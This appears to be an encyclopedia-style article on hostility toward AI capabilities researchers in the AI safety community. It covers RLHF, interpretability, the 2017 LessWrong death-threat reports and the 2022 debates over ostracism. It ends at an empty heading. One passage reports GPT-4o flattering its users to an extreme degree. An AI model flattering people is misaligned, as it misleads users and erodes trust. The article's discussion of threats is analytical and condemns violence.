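# Hostility toward AI capabilities researchers in the AI safety community, and its reported effects on machine learning researchers

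## Capabilities research, safety research and the groups involved

Some people who worry that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe consider research that makes AI more capable harmful, and some of them think the same of the researchers. Most of the resulting hostility has been argument on internet forums and social media. Some people have also called for jobs at AI companies to be treated as shameful, and there are anonymous reports of death threats. In 2025 and 2026, threats and attacks against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started a dispute over whether warnings of human extinction encourage violence.

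Most of the critics belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. No organisation speaks for it. Many of its members do capabilities research or work alongside people who do, and many object to any hostility toward capabilities researchers.

### Two kinds of research and a disputed line

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more general, such as a better training method or a design that lets a model handle longer documents. Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems do what their designers intend. A single project can be both, because capabilities research is defined by its effect and safety research by its intention. Most machine learning (ML) research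 is neither. For example, making a program read X-rays more accurately improves it at one narrow task but probably does little to make AI in general more powerful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known project that meets both definitions. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding success. This is easy when a programmer can write down a score, as in a video game, and hard when the task is to scramble an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the written score with human judgement. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better of the two. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the first program trained to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano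 and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, said they were motivated both by the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives other than ours and by the possibility of extending the reach of machine learning.

Five years later OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank GPT-3's outputs, then trained new versions of the model, named InstructGPT, on the results. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the prompt supplied all the facts, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Performance on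 some standard tests fell, but the team found a way to recover much of the loss.

A model that makes things up less often and follows instructions is safer in one sense and also a better product. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an enthusiastic post from soon after InstructGPT's release, recommended the work even to people with no interest in alignment, because it achieved equal performance with a model about a hundredth of the size. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers. ChatGPT's popularity drew money and competitors into the field.

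Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, did not think that developing RLHF for safety had been a mistake. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that researchers can hardly study the harder problems of alignment before someone has built the simple solutions, and that other teams would have developed RLHF anyway. His guess, which he called a wild one, was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Critics in the safety community answered that RLHF was the main thing that turned GPT-3 into something the public wanted, and that the investment that followed did real damage. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF, which cannot be tested. Christiano believed that ordinary training on good sample dialogues would have produced nearly the same product. Researchers also doubt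 how much the method improves safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* describes fundamental limitations, beginning with the fact that different people have different preferences.

Interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, raises the same difficulty, though the matter is less settled. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the goal to a highly precise MRI scan of a model. Safety researchers want such a scan to check whether a system has hidden aims. An engineer could use the same scan to find out why a model makes mistakes and build a better one.

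Interpretability research has already improved capabilities on a modest scale. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several cases. In 2013 two researchers used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find one that beat the existing record. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better versions of an alternative to the standard language-model design. Potts, an enthusiast for the field, could name no comparable success for safety. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required examining the model's internals.

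There is little evidence that interpretability research has made models much more capable. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report that most citations of interpretability papers are for their ideas, not for changes to how people train or design models. The worry is mostly about future gains. Orgad and colleagues expect that interpretability could speed up the design of new models by narrowing the range of changes worth trying. Goodfire, an interpretability company, plans to use its tools to shape what a model learns from each item of training data. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) raises the possibility that training a model to be easier to interpret could in itself make it more capable, though this is still speculation.

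Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used measurement to try to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on that dimension as its capabilities score, then measured how closely the ranking of models by this score correlated with their ranking on each safety test. They counted any correlation under 40% as low; tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with the capabilities score. A company can therefore improve its result on such a test by training a stronger model and then advertise the improvement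 as safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Ren and colleagues would count work as safety research only if its goals are empirically separable from general capability.

Their method classifies tests, however, while the disputes in the safety community are about projects and people. A researcher's technique may score well on a safety test that is properly separated from capabilities and still speed up everyone else's work.

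### The argument that capabilities work is harmful

Behind the hostility is an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems far more capable than present ones may kill everyone.
2. Safety research can lower that risk, but it needs time.
3. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research.
4. So each contribution to capabilities research adds to the risk.

ML researchers who reject the argument commonly reject the first premise. Some think present methods will never lead to such systems. Others expect engineers to find and correct dangerous behaviour step by step, as they have with other machines. The premise has support inside the industry. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei also comes close to the second premise when he writes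 that interpretability research must move fast to mature in time to matter. So a person can accept much of the argument and still run a company that builds frontier models, the most advanced systems of their day.

Some people in the safety community dispute the third premise. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to come late, when researchers can experiment on systems that are close to dangerous. On that view, a year gained early is worth much less than a year gained near the end. He also argues that holding back useful techniques now may make later progress faster and more abrupt, once people realise what the systems can do.

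Many researchers also resist the conclusion as it applies to them. They say that their own paper is a tiny part of the whole, that somebody else would have written it within months, and that the argument leaves out the benefits of better AI, in medicine for example. People who make the argument reply that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. If someone believes that a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that each day contributes equally, then a single day's delay lowers it by about 0.003 of a percentage point. In a population of eight billion, that is roughly 220,000 fewer expected deaths. Someone with these beliefs would consider a paper that speeds up the field by a day a grave matter, while someone who puts the risk near zero would consider it harmless and the accusation absurd or insulting, though neither has made an error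 in arithmetic.

Even if the conclusion is true, it is about the effects of the work and doesn't establish that the researcher is to blame. Blame also requires, for instance, that the researcher knew of the danger or had no excuse for not knowing. Someone who has considered the first premise and honestly thinks it false is in a different position from someone who accepts it and keeps doing the work for the salary.

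### The groups

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky was among the first to argue at length that an AI much more intelligent than people would probably destroy them, and much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on the site. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good. Some of its members work on AI risk, but many work on global poverty or animal welfare and have no stake in these disputes. The two communities share many but not all of their members, and neither has an agreed position on capabilities research. Some effective altruists want to halt development of the most powerful systems, while others have taken jobs at the companies that build them.

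Safety staff inside AI companies are in the most awkward position. OpenAI's Alignment team, which made InstructGPT, for example, described its work as safety research, but some in the safety community resented the founding of OpenAI itself. Critics sometimes count such staff as capabilities researchers, and sometimes as allies whose presence makes the companies look more responsible than they are. The staff often have friends and former colleagues among these critics.

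Protest groups came later and draw supporters from a wider public. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems, and protests only within the law. Stop AI, founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Its members have used civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Both groups say they are non-violent.

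Most ML researchers belong neither to the safety community nor to a frontier company. They work in universities, hospitals, banks and technology firms. People who denounce "capabilities researchers" seldom say whether they use the term broadly enough to include this larger group.

### Levels of conduct and grades of evidence

"Hostility" can mean anything from a harsh review to arson. The cases involve five levels of conduct. The examples in the table are invented.

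| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the work | A claim that research is harmful or mistaken | "This paper will shorten the time we have left" |
| Criticism of the person | A judgement on someone's character or motives | "He knows the danger and wants the money" |
| Social or professional sanction | A cost that people impose, or urge others to impose, because of someone's work | Refusing to hire or befriend anyone from a certain company |
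| Threat | An expression of intent to harm someone physically | A message announcing an attack on a researcher's home |
| Violence | Physical force against people, or against property in a way that could hurt them | Setting fire to an occupied office |

Some conduct is close to the boundary between two levels. A prediction that somebody will attack an AI company is not a threat, although a reader may take it for one. Wishing a researcher dead is extreme personal abuse, and it becomes a threat only when the speaker conveys an intention to act. Blocking a doorway is illegal in many places but hurts nobody, so it belongs with sanction. The levels are ordered by severity, which does not imply that one leads to another.

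The evidence also varies. An event is documented when other people can check a record of it, such as the original post, a video or a court filing. A first-hand report comes from the person affected, and a second-hand report comes from someone who heard about the event. An anonymous report may be either, and sometimes it is impossible to tell which. Readers do not know who is speaking, so they cannot judge the speaker's honesty or ask further questions. However, people who receive threats have good reason to conceal their names, so anonymity does not suggest that a report is made up.

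A record may also document less than it appears to. If a forum user writes that a friend has received death threats, the comment is only second-hand evidence of the threats. If prosecutors charge a man with an attack, the court file documents the charge, but his guilt remains an allegation until he admits it or a court convicts him.

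## The 2017 report of death threats on LessWrong

In 2017 an anonymous LessWrong user wrote that other users of the site had threatened to kill them because of their work on AI. Another commenter described an ML researcher who was afraid that rationalists would murder him. Both comments appeared under a post that criticised OpenAI and did not mention violence. No corroboration of either account is known, and at least one person later retold them in a stronger form.

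### Hoffman's criticism of OpenAI

Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that people who gave money to make AI safer had funded work that made it less safe. He published the post on his blog in early April and copied it to LessWrong. OpenAI was then a young non-profit that hired leading researchers to advance the field and published much of what they found. Hoffman called this work "capacity research", meaning capabilities research.

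Hoffman considered two possibilities. In the first, OpenAI and its rival DeepMind were doing research that could lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. DeepMind had been well ahead of everyone else, and Hoffman thought that a laboratory with such a lead could stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. With OpenAI close behind, each laboratory had a reason to skip safety steps, because it feared the other would finish first with something worse. OpenAI also published its results, which helped groups that might care less about safety than either laboratory.

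In the second possibility, which Hoffman thought more likely, the two laboratories were mostly not working on anything relevant to superintelligence, and OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from the people who were. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, had just made the largest grant in its history to OpenAI ($30 million, according to a commenter). The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined, and that Karnofsky would now spend some of his AI safety time on OpenAI.

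Hoffman criticised OpenAI but spoke well of its staff. He wrote that its founders were trying to do good, and he described Christiano, his former housemate, as one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety he knew of. He warned that his opinion might change a lot as he learned more. His harshest remark was that he had discussed the idea behind OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk, and none of them would defend it as their own opinion.

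Several readers of the blog disagreed with Hoffman. One pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI research groups older than OpenAI, so it made little sense to describe a race between two laboratories. Hoffman conceded that DeepMind might matter less than he had believed. Andrew Schreiber agreed that a race was starting but thought OpenAI had contributed very little to it compared with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one and alarmed scientists and officials across Asia. Another reader expected people to take warnings more seriously from an organisation that was good at building AI than from safety specialists, who had struggled to get people to listen.

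In the rudest exchange on the blog, one commenter called Christiano the least careful of the serious safety researchers. Christiano replied that the comment was frustrating and asked which unstated assumptions the commenter had in mind. Others objected that the accusation came without an argument, and the commenter later published a full critique of Christiano's approach. Some of the criticism was personal, but none of it was threatening.

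### The researcher who feared murder

In the LessWrong comments under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a commenter described a man in one of the top ML groups who was "literally less worried about superintelligence than he is about getting murdered by rationalists". The commenter called this an extreme point of view. They said most ML researchers simply saw people who worry about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi", and that rationalists ought to know they had this problem.

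This is second-hand evidence of a researcher's fear. The commenter did not say that anyone had threatened him, or what had made him afraid. It is also unclear how well the two knew each other. The researcher is "a guy I know" in the comment but "a friend of mine" where it is quoted in a reply, so the commenter may have changed the wording.

The statement is also a comparison, which can be true even when both fears are slight. Someone who thinks superintelligence has almost no chance of arriving may fear it less than murder and still worry little about murder. One commenter made much the same point, replying that a researcher who considers the danger from current methods small enough could reasonably put a higher probability on the rationalist community including a follower of the Unabomber, the American who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against modern technology.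 The commenter added that Christianity teaches love of one's neighbour, yet some Christians have bombed abortion clinics.

One person joked that the community had so far returned its visiting AI researchers alive. Another thought that if superintelligence was coming soon, humanity was doomed, largely because of the general contempt for AI risk. A podcast host asked to interview the frightened researcher. The commenter replied that the researcher might talk off the record and offered to ask him, but no interview seems to have followed.

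An employee of an ML startup, probably the user Darklight, disputed the claim about contempt. The employee said that colleagues at the startup, which a large technology company had recently bought, had debated superintelligence over lunch and did not consider people who worried about it to be cranks. They expected it to become a serious problem one day. But their own models needed a great deal of engineering to manage fairly simple language tasks, such as answering questions about a text, and none of them could see how solving those problems would suddenly produce a superintelligence. The employee expected researchers to become much more careful if AGI ever came within reach.

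The thread contains two accounts of what ML researchers thought of AI risk, each from one person with a small circle of acquaintances. The employee acknowledged that they might be an outlier and did not mention any fear of rationalists. Neither account is enough to establish how common an attitude was. If the first commenter was right, though, dismissal was far more common than fear, and fear of murder was rare enough to be notable.

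### The plea against violence

One commenter replied to the murder remark by telling anyone who might be considering an attack on AI researchers "don't". The commenter seems to have been Hoffman himself, since the reply recommends telling people one's concerns openly, "like I am doing". He expected an attack to make humanity even less safe, though he admitted he didn't know how. He argued that this is why people need deontological injunctions, rules they keep even when a calculation seems to favour breaking them. Such rules, in his view, protect people from harming their own interests in ways that are hard to foresee.

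Hoffman's post had warned of a race between laboratories that would cut corners because they distrusted each other. The writer's more specific reason was that such a race would be much worse if researchers also feared that AI safety people would murder them. The writer said that people who were worried should speak openly and organise legitimate ways to fix the problem.

The user Vaniver added an argument known as the unilateralist's curse, which applies when any one of many people could take a drastic step alone and the consequences would fall on everyone. If the step would be a disaster, and 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of judging it a good idea, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is about 95%. Whoever goes ahead is therefore likely to have misjudged the step. Anyone who is tempted to act and notices that nobody else has should take the others' restraint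 as evidence of a mistake in their own reasoning.

These are good arguments, and they are all about consequences. Neither writer said that murder is wrong whatever it achieves, perhaps because that seemed obvious, or because someone considering murder would already have rejected that principle. A reader from outside the community could easily have found this unsettling. In the same discussion, the anonymous author complained that people in the community had talked about killing in much this way, as a question to settle by weighing outcomes.

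### The anonymous testimony

The second commenter began by asking whether the first was describing them. They wrote that the description fitted "to a T", except that their day job was not in ML. They had an AGI project and implied that they were an open-source programmer. Somebody replied that they were unlikely to be the same person, because people in the top ML groups were not doing anything close to AGI. The comments therefore almost certainly concern two people: an ML researcher who was afraid but, as far as anyone has reported, had not received a threat, and someone who had received threats but did not do ML for a living.

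The author said that when they had posted under their real name, LessWrong users had sent them death threats online, so the author now used an anonymous account shared with several people. The author also said that someone at a meetup had told them that if the AGI project ever became too powerful, the speaker would "personally hunt me down and kill me", and the author believed the speaker meant it.

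In a later comment, the author also wrote that people had said several times, in casual conversation, that if the technology advanced far enough, there would be a moral obligation to murder the author to stop it. According to the author, they discussed this as one would debate the most effective charity to donate to.

The statement at the meetup, if it happened as described, was a threat even though it was conditional, because the speaker said what they would do if the condition were met. The conversations about moral obligation are harder to classify. People often follow a moral theory to a horrible conclusion to show what is wrong with the theory, as when a philosophy student says that utilitarianism would have a surgeon kill one patient to save five. The author evidently thought the speakers endorsed the conclusion, and may have been right. But even if every speaker was only exploring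 an idea, telling someone that it might become right to kill them is different from discussing the surgeon in a seminar, and the listener could reasonably be frightened.

The author wrote that they had once been willing to take existential risk from AI seriously ("I was unconvinced, but ready to be convinced"), but no longer wanted to consider an ideology that led people to make death threats against peaceful programmers. This is one person's account of their own reasons, and it is the most direct statement in the thread that hostility turned somebody away from AI safety.

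### Whether to believe it

A commenter who had received several death threats over research on darknet markets challenged the author to prove the claim. The commenter counted at least three claimed threats and reasoned that copies should exist, since at least two had arrived online. The commenter said the author should publish the copies and name the people responsible, because although death threats are almost never carried out, they broke LessWrong's rules, spread distrust and ruined the community's reputation.

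The challenger's second worry was that the story might be a hoax. An anonymous accusation with no details can do a lot of damage as people repeat and exaggerate it. The challenger gave the example of "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from 2010 about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The challenger said that one or two LessWrong users had briefly worried about it, and that seven years later journalists were still writing that it had terrified the community. The challenger also found it suspicious that another throwaway account had just posted an attack on a neighbouring forum, citing unnamed experts.

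The challenger gave one more precedent, a pseudonymous blogger who had criticised the community and lied about his credentials. Another anonymous commenter objected that somebody had since confirmed the blogger's physics doctorate. A further reply said that both were right, because the blogger had that doctorate but had also used a false account to claim a mathematics doctorate he did not have and to criticise an AI safety organisation's papers. So people had used false identities to discredit AI safety before, though this doesn't show that the testimony's author was doing so.

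The author agreed that death threats were serious, resented the suggestion of a hoax, and refused to name anyone. They said that publishing names might help the community, but it would draw more attention to them and would not protect their family. They also thought the challenger had missed the point, because they felt threatened by the community rather than by the individuals who made "juvenile threats". They added that they were not the only one, but did not say who else they meant.

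The refusal to name anyone does not help a reader decide whether the report is true, because a hoaxer would have to refuse and an honest person with a family might well refuse to name people who had talked of killing them. Another commenter suggested that someone trusted post the information with the identifying details removed, but the author does not appear to have taken this up. Someone also asked whether the threats were recent, and wondered if the community had grown gentler as it became more closely associated with effective altruism, but nobody answered.

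Some details make the author's account more credible. The story about the meetup is fairly specific, and using the shared account makes sense as a response to threats that came after posting under a real name. The author also volunteered that, so far, nobody they thought capable of harming them had stalked them, which weakens the story in a way that someone inventing it to damage the community would have had no reason to do.

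However, the author gave no date or place and did not quote any of the messages. The two comments also seem slightly inconsistent, since the author described the person at the meetup as "quite serious" in the first but referred to juvenile threats in the second. The author may have meant only the online messages in the second comment, but nobody asked for clarification.

Readers also cannot be sure that the same person wrote both comments, because the account was shared. LessWrong had such an account in 2017, called username2. In *All of username2's Comments + Replies*, one of its users addresses the others as "Fellow username2s", and three consecutive comments in one conversation come from the account. The two comments containing the testimony fit together well enough to suggest a single author, but a reader who wanted to question the witness could not have been certain who was answering.

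The challenger made too much of the missing copies. The author said only that LessWrong users had sent the threats "online", which could mean private messages, email or another website, so the threats could be absent from LessWrong's public pages even if the story is true. The author did not mention going to the police. Threats against OpenAI in later years left police records, but the only evidence for the 2017 threats is the word of an unnamed person. The account is best described as an uncorroborated but plausible first-hand report of threats from a small, unknown number of people.

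### The author's explanation

The author blamed "ruthless utilitarianism" and the slogan "shut up and multiply". Utilitarianism judges an act by the total good and harm it causes. The slogan, from Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong, means roughly that when lives are at stake, people should do the arithmetic and trust the answer over their feelings. The author argued that people who think this way can easily justify murdering one person, or threatening to, if they imagine it will save the world.

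Someone who believes that each day's delay in AI is worth hundreds of thousands of expected lives could see a single researcher's interests as very small by comparison. The author objected that the inputs are guesses, since nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is or what one programmer contributes to it, and thought such an uncertain calculation should never be taken seriously. The author also agreed with Vaniver about the unilateralist's curse.

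A utilitarian could accept all of that and conclude that utilitarianism, applied properly, forbids the murder. The calculation has to include the chance of being wrong, the other researchers who would carry on the work, and the frightened, secretive race predicted in the plea against violence. The author's complaint is best understood as being about people who do the calculation badly and with confidence, and every moral theory has followers like that.

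The theory is a weak explanation of the threats. The author reported what the person at the meetup had said but not why, so the casual conversations support a link with utilitarian reasoning more than the threats do. People also send death threats for reasons unrelated to philosophy. The challenger had received several over darknet markets, presumably from people who were just angry. By claiming that "something about the rationalist community" causes the behaviour, the author also holds thousands of people responsible for the words of a few. Members of that community had condemned violence in the same thread before anyone asked them to.

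### The retelling in 2022

The thread came up again five years later, in the comments on Kaj Sotala's *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022). One commenter, who had recently written a post asking why LessWrong was not more opposed to capabilities research, said that the site had seemed mostly neutral until then. Another disagreed and, on 5 June 2022, linked to Hoffman's post as an example of an older negative attitude. The first commenter answered that Hoffman's post and its commenters had criticised OpenAI's plan to give AI to everyone, which was different from criticising capabilities gains or ML researchers in general.

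The next person to reply told readers to look at the comments under Hoffman's post as well. This person said commenters there mention that LessWrong had been so negative about capabilities progress that "multiple ML researchers have been concerned about getting murdered by rationalists" and had received "literal death threats".

| The 2022 comment | The 2017 thread |
|---|---|
| Several ML researchers feared murder | An acquaintance said this of one ML researcher; the anonymous author also felt threatened, but had a day job outside ML |
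| They received death threats | Only the anonymous author reported receiving any |
| The cause was LessWrong's negative attitude to capabilities progress | The anonymous author blamed utilitarian reasoning |

Even if the anonymous author counts as an ML researcher because of the AGI project, that makes two frightened researchers, only one of whom had reported threats. The retelling merges the two, so it seems as if several professional researchers had each received death threats. It also leaves out that the only witness was anonymous, and that another user had demanded evidence and none had appeared. The writer did say that "people mention" these things and pointed to the thread, so there is no reason to suspect an intention to mislead. But a reader who didn't check the thread would have come away believing in a pattern of threats against ML researchers, for which it provides no evidence.

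The thread has better evidence than the death threats on the narrower question of whether LessWrong users had objected to capabilities research before 2022. One commenter in 2017 plainly objected to capabilities work as such, writing that Gym and Universe, free software that OpenAI had released for training and testing AI systems, had "probably made the world slightly worse, by slightly accelerating AI progress". The same commenter thought the software might still do some good if a better reputation helped OpenAI spread concern about safety. Others in the discussion defended openness or looked forward to the benefits of AI.

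## The 2022 debate over discouraging capabilities work

In 2022 some members of the AI safety community began to ask publicly why the community was so friendly with capabilities researchers. They argued that people who believed advanced AI was likely to kill everyone should ask these researchers to stop their work, or should at least stop admiring them. Their suggestions ranged from polite conversation to ostracism, and none of the main writers proposed violence.

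### Yudkowsky on OpenAI and on dying with dignity

The year before, in a Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, Yudkowsky had written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the net impact of their lives was their share of that harm "plus a rounding error". The obvious target was Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder who also makes rockets and electric cars. Read literally, the remark may also cover the well-known safety researchers Christiano and Amodei, who had both attended an early dinner about starting the organisation.

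Yudkowsky was judging consequences, and people can do great harm while trying to prevent it. Musk had helped start OpenAI because he was worried about AI. But people find it hard to hear a judgment on the net impact of their lives as criticism of their work alone.

He complained that OpenAI had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people building AI. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, LessWrong users tried to work out what he meant. One blamed the publication of results and a race between laboratories, much as Hoffman had in 2017. Another doubted that the cooperation would have lasted anyway. They also disagreed about whether to have the conversation in public, because some feared a culture war. A person who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years favoured talking openly, but wrote that "this" had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times",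 and that newer colleagues suffered from it too. It isn't clear whether "this" meant the criticism or the question of whether their employer was making a catastrophe more likely.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a LessWrong post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation he founded, had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, so people should stop asking whether a plan would save the world and ask whether it improved the odds at all, which he called dying with more dignity. Several readers took the post as a warning against unethical acts committed in desperation. Yudkowsky also expected little from persuasion, reasoning that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

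TIME (2023) reported that MIRI had changed its mission and that the announcement was not an April Fools' joke. This is only partly right. According to an explanation Yudkowsky endorsed, the title and one of the answers at the end were jokes, and the rest was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from a reader who disliked the framing, supports this explanation, since the reader had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of the same things on other days.

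### lc's strategy of delay

A few days later, a LessWrong user called lc responded with a post titled "What an Actually Pessimistic AI Containment Strategy Looks Like". It began with Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. lc wrote that Israel builds missile defences but does not rely on them, and also tries to delay the programme through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. lc argued that telling an Israeli strategist Iran will eventually get the bomb would not change this approach, because Israelis stay alive for each year that Iran doesn't have one.

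In the analogy, alignment research is the missile defence. lc thought that people who expected alignment to fail should put far more effort into delay, and was surprised that "get existing top AGI researchers to stop" was a "quasi-taboo" idea. lc knew of no earlier LessWrong post on the subject. lc proposed outreach and non-violent resistance directed at researchers in places like DeepMind. An organisation would talk to them repeatedly, test which approaches worked, and help those who wanted to leave find other careers. From the pessimist's point of view, these researchers were already "doing the worst thing in the world". lc saw this as an advantage, because warning the public that AI could become very powerful might attract new people to the field.

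lc had tried this once, on EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that released open versions of the kind of language model OpenAI kept private. Many of its members already accepted the arguments about AI risk. lc joined their chat server and argued with several of them for about an hour, very politely by lc's account. Some conceded that publishing a certain technique had been bad, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work. EleutherAI afterwards did more alignment research. But its members had already mentioned such plans, and lc admitted to having no idea whether the conversation had made a lasting difference.

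This evidence is thin, and it comes from an unusually receptive group. One commenter said that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs and would probably react badly to the same approach. In the most prominent comment, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that a researcher accused by a stranger of hastening the apocalypse would tell the stranger to go away, and would then be less willing to listen to anyone who came later with a better argument. Byrnes wanted the community to see capabilities researchers as future allies. He agreed that people could be blunter with someone who already believed in the danger, and he thought this was why the EleutherAI conversation had gone well.

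Another commenter worried that outreach would work best on researchers who cared about safety, leaving the field to those who didn't. lc replied that a researcher's concern for alignment mattered little if their work was speeding up AGI.

lc had written only of outreach and non-violent resistance, but the Israeli campaign in the analogy includes sabotage and, allegedly, the killing of scientists. One reader remarked that non-violence was not the first thing the analogy brought to mind, and another asked people not to physically harm AI researchers. Even without any suggestion of violence, the analogy compares researchers to scientists working for a hostile state, whereas Byrnes treated them as future allies.

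### Capabilities researchers at EA events

On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, a user called agrippa asked why they kept meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers" in EA circles. agrippa had thought the movement agreed that capabilities work was about the worst thing a person could do. Yet people at parties mentioned their jobs at OpenAI or its competitors, and everyone acted as if this were normal. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, even advertised ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

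agrippa thought there was a strong argument for ostracism. A movement that gives people status for doing good should take it away when they do the opposite, and its members would surely shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry. agrippa did not think the movement's small size made this pointless, because people who care what effective altruists think of them can change under that pressure. agrippa had become vegan for much the same reason.

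In reply, one commenter listed several reasons why a safety-minded person might work at a leading laboratory. If effective altruists refused such jobs, people who cared less about safety would take them. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind existed because safety-minded people had joined, and a few companies with a clear lead would find it easier to agree to hold back. The commenter thought ostracising these researchers would be a "huge error". Another commenter doubted that ostracism could work, because capabilities researchers far outnumbered the safety community. If the researchers resented being shunned, they could put more people off alignment than the shunning drove out of capabilities work.

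The first objection applies to people who join a laboratory to make it safer, but agrippa was complaining about those who offered no safety reason for their jobs, and had explicitly excluded people who believed that alignment required some capabilities work. The second applies to everyone, but it is a prediction, and nobody in the thread had evidence about how researchers respond to being shunned.

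Some people preferred a milder response. One resolved to tell capabilities researchers that their work was very harmful while staying cordial with them. agrippa suggested that people who claimed to be learning skills for later safety work should make specific public commitments and face shunning if they broke them. Another commenter defended the existing tolerance, arguing that capabilities jobs were among the best training for alignment. About four years later, somebody asked for an update, and apparently the same commenter replied that agrippa had been closer to the truth. The commenter now thought it would have been better to ask whether anyone could distinguish alignment from capabilities research clearly enough to know whom to ostracise.

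### Sotala's case that capabilities work helps

All of this assumed that capabilities research was harmful. In June 2022 Kaj Sotala, who had once researched AI strategy, questioned that assumption in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*. His argument resembles Christiano's view that the most useful safety work will come late, but he drew the stronger conclusion that capabilities research now might be good.

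Sotala had given up strategy research because everything depended on what AGI would look like, and nobody knew. Researchers could not align systems they did not understand, and they learned about such systems by building them. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, was running language model experiments that would have been impossible ten years earlier. When InstructGPT was asked a question it could not answer, it produced confident nonsense. This gave safety researchers a small, real example of something like deception to study, and it gave capabilities researchers a commercial reason to fix the problem. Sotala feared that if the field held back now, computers and the understanding of the brain would keep improving, and progress would later come too fast for anyone to learn from it.

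The user johnswentworth replied that most capabilities work does not even try to understand how intelligence works. He compared it to testing a new engine. An engineer learns a little if the engine runs surprisingly well, but has to measure the temperature, pressure and friction inside to find out why. He said AI researchers were mostly not doing that. Someone, probably Sotala, answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet, and that interpretability researchers were starting to study the inside of image models only because somebody had built the models first. The same commenter predicted that the field would turn to theory once trial and error stopped producing easy gains.

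A second critic accepted that some alignment work has to wait for more advanced systems, but said that Sotala's case depended on the assumption that more capabilities research now would make the arrival of AGI more gradual. If it only brought the same events forward by some years, the critic argued, the effect would be the same as putting every alignment researcher to sleep for those years. The critic thought that the necessary hardware probably existed already and that the main thing missing was the right algorithms, which capabilities researchers look for. In that case, no other bottleneck would keep progress slow and steady, and most of the benefit Sotala described would disappear.

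Another commenter illustrated the choice with hypothetical numbers, comparing ten years before AGI, with the right kind of system to study only in the last two, to six years with that system available throughout. Someone who thinks alignment depends mainly on experiments should prefer the six years, while someone who thinks it depends on theory that takes a long time to develop should prefer the ten. The disagreement affects how the community should treat capabilities researchers, because if Sotala was right, it would be shaming people whose work helps it.

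### Alexander's fossil fuel community

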